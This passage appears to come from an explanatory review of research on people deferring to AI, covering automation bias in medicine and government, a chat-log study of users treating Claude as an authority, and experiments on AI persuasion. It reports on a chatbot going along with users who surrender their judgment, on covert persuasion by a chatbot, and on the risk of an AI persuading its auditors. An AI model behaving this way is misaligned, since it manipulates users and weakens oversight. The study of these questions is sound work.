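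The AI was switched off, so it could not have misled these doctors. They may have lost some skill, or they may have searched the screen less actively after getting used to a system that pointed things out. The second resembles an omission error that continues after the aid has gone. A change in attention is perhaps more likely, because a few months seems a short time for doctors with long experience to lose their skill.

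The study can't establish that AI caused the drop in detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients can differ in other ways, and the clinics may have become busier. The study also had no comparison clinics that went without AI over the same months, where a similar drop would have made AI an unlikely cause.

There is less evidence in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively examined the independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Beginners might learn from seeing what the system marks, while experts might become less watchful. But with only six doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

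The harm from losing unaided skill depends on how often doctors have to work without the AI and how much it helps when they use it. Randomized trials led doctors to expect higher detection rates, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of routine practice have cast doubt on the benefit. A clinic's doctors could therefore become less skilled at working without the AI while gaining little from using it.

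### Officials and the advice they expect

Government offices use algorithms to predict, for example, which benefit claims need checking. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc published three experiments on such advice in 2023, all in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people judged a teacher's performance using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the researchers concluded that there was no automation bias.

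That conclusion depends on Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's definition. They asked whether people gave an algorithm extra weight because it was an algorithm, whereas Skitka counted every wrong instruction that people followed. Their participants could have relied too much on both human and algorithmic advisers and still produced this result. The result still counts against the idea that machines have a special authority over people, and it is consistent with the experiments on AI supervisors.

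The second experiment replicated the finding and varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, which the researchers call selective adherence, appeared to a similar degree with algorithmic and human advice.

Overall acceptance rates can hide selective adherence. In a hypothetical office, an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 20 minority teachers and 20 others. Officials accept 70 percent of these predictions for the minority teachers and 50 percent for the others, so the errors harm 14 minority teachers and 10 others. The algorithm treated both groups alike, and the overall acceptance rate of 60 percent does not show that officials treated them differently.

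The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias but, unlike the second, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly through an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal. Officials may always have been more careful than the participants in the second experiment, or the selective adherence found there may have been partly due to chance.

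In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, the same two researchers call for more attention to the organizations in which officials use algorithms. For instance, an official who has to justify every departure from a risk score in writing may follow the score whether or not they trust it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Being able to override the output helps someone who already suspects a mistake. Awareness of automation bias is supposed to help people notice mistakes, but the results from the trained doctors in Pakistan suggest that it often won't be enough.

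In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that simply placing a person in front of a military AI system creates a false sense of security. Sometimes the person is the weaker part. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

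### Users who treat a chatbot as an authority

Chat logs show how people use AI outside experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. One model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on several scales. Three measured whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Others measured conditions that might make such distortion more likely, including "authority projection". Telling the chatbot that it was the expert on some subject counted as mild authority projection, regularly placing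 its judgment above one's own as moderate, and submitting to it completely as severe.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates for the severe level:

| What the model looked for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 |

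If 1 in 3,900 conversations involved severe authority projection, there would be about 26,000 such conversations among 100 million a day. Mild cases were more common, at about 1 in 175. Oddly, moderate cases were rarer than severe ones, at about 1 in 8,500.

In the descriptions of these conversations, many users called the chatbot "Master", sometimes as part of creative or sexual role-play, and a word like that may have been enough for a severe rating. In the second most common type, users demanded that the chatbot call *them* "Master", which is the reverse of deference. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these were classification errors. The severe rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many people sincerely submit to a chatbot.

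More than 95 percent of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. It is also the wrong test for severe cases, because they are so rare. If the model wrongly flagged only one ordinary conversation in 4,000 as severe, those errors alone would account for almost the whole severe rate.

The researchers could also have missed a great deal of deference in the logs. A user who accepts an answer about two medicines leaves the same record as one who checks it with a pharmacist, since neither has any reason to type "you know better than me". The researchers saw each conversation separately and didn't know what users did next, what they would have done without the chatbot or, in many cases, whether its advice was good. The initial screening also removed many technical conversations, where people may rely heavily on wrong answers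 about code or calculations.

The rates are per conversation, so they don't measure how many people are affected. If everyone had ten conversations a week and severe cases were spread evenly, about one user in 390 would have a severe case in a given week. If a few heavy users accounted for most of the cases, far fewer people would be affected.

In a few conversations, users said they had acted on what the chatbot told them. About 0.048 percent of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018 percent showed signs that the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that the chatbot drafted, and regretted it. One typical complaint was "you made me do stupid things". Blaming the chatbot in this way resembles Milgram's agentic state, but it may be an excuse, as it may have been for his participants.

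Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, those with more authority projection more often contained signs that the harm had occurred. That would support the idea that seeing an AI as an authority makes people act on its advice. However, the same model rated both authority projection and signs of harm from the same text, so it could have rated a dramatic conversation highly on both.

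The clearest pattern in the logs was users asking for direction, with questions such as "what should I do" and "am I wrong". They usually accepted the reply with little resistance. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude goes along with it. In Milgram's experiments, by contrast, the experimenter ordered the teachers to continue, and many protested even as they obeyed.

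Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Their ratings fell below average when conversations showed signs that users had acted against their own values. A company that trains its chatbot on immediate ratings could therefore reward advice that people later regret.

### Persuasion without authority

A chatbot can also influence people who don't defer to it, by persuading them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

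*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. AI moved ratings by about 14 points more than a conversation about another topic did. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3 points, even though they chose the topics and had paid preparation time. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points.

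The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. So even a person who asks for reasons and changes their mind only because of them can end up relying on false information.

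AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in the last experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser increased it by 7 pence. ChatGPT hadn't increased donations in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, but its job there was to advise people, while the AI in this experiment was instructed to get them to donate.

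Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All these participants had agreed to take part in a conversation, and getting people to agree to that would be a large part of a real campaign's task.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views when they haven't agreed to a debate. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question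 about the policy, the eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

The comparison makes covert persuasion look slightly weaker than it was. On the full attitude scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of covert persuasion, not 21 times. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. If that effect faded as much as the AI's did in Hackenburg's follow-up, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months. The covert chatbot also had to wait for users to mention the policy, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

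That last point helps explain why influence is weak in practice and isn't a flaw in the experiment. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies because chatbots can't force people into an open debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects in studies haven't shown up in the real world. This is less reassuring about workplaces, where someone whose job is to review an AI's proposals has to read its arguments every day. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI could persuade the people who audit it.

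### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks these kinds of evidence by how well they can show that AI caused a change in what people concluded or did.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials with planted errors | Faulty advice makes trained doctors less accurate than sound advice does | How often this happens with real systems and patients |
| Eight-week field experiment | Covert argument in ordinary chatbot use has little effect on one political view | Other subjects, and users who seek advice |
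| Persuasion experiments | AI can change the minds of people who agree to a conversation | Whether people would have that conversation unprompted |
| Experiments on algorithmic advice in government | People give an algorithm no more weight than a human expert | Whether they give both too much |
| Before-and-after study of endoscopists | Unaided detection fell after AI arrived | Whether AI was the cause |
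| Chat logs | Some users openly hand decisions to a chatbot | How many people do so, and what they would have done otherwise |

The evidence would rank differently on how common deference is in daily life. The trials with doctors would drop to near the bottom, because the researchers decided how often the advice was wrong. The logs would move up, despite their faults, because they record what people chose to ask.

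The most useful missing study would follow professionals through ordinary work and look at the cases where their AI system was wrong. It would have to be large, because collecting 500 errors from a system that is wrong 2 percent of the time would take about 25,000 consultations. Someone would also have to establish the right answer in each one.
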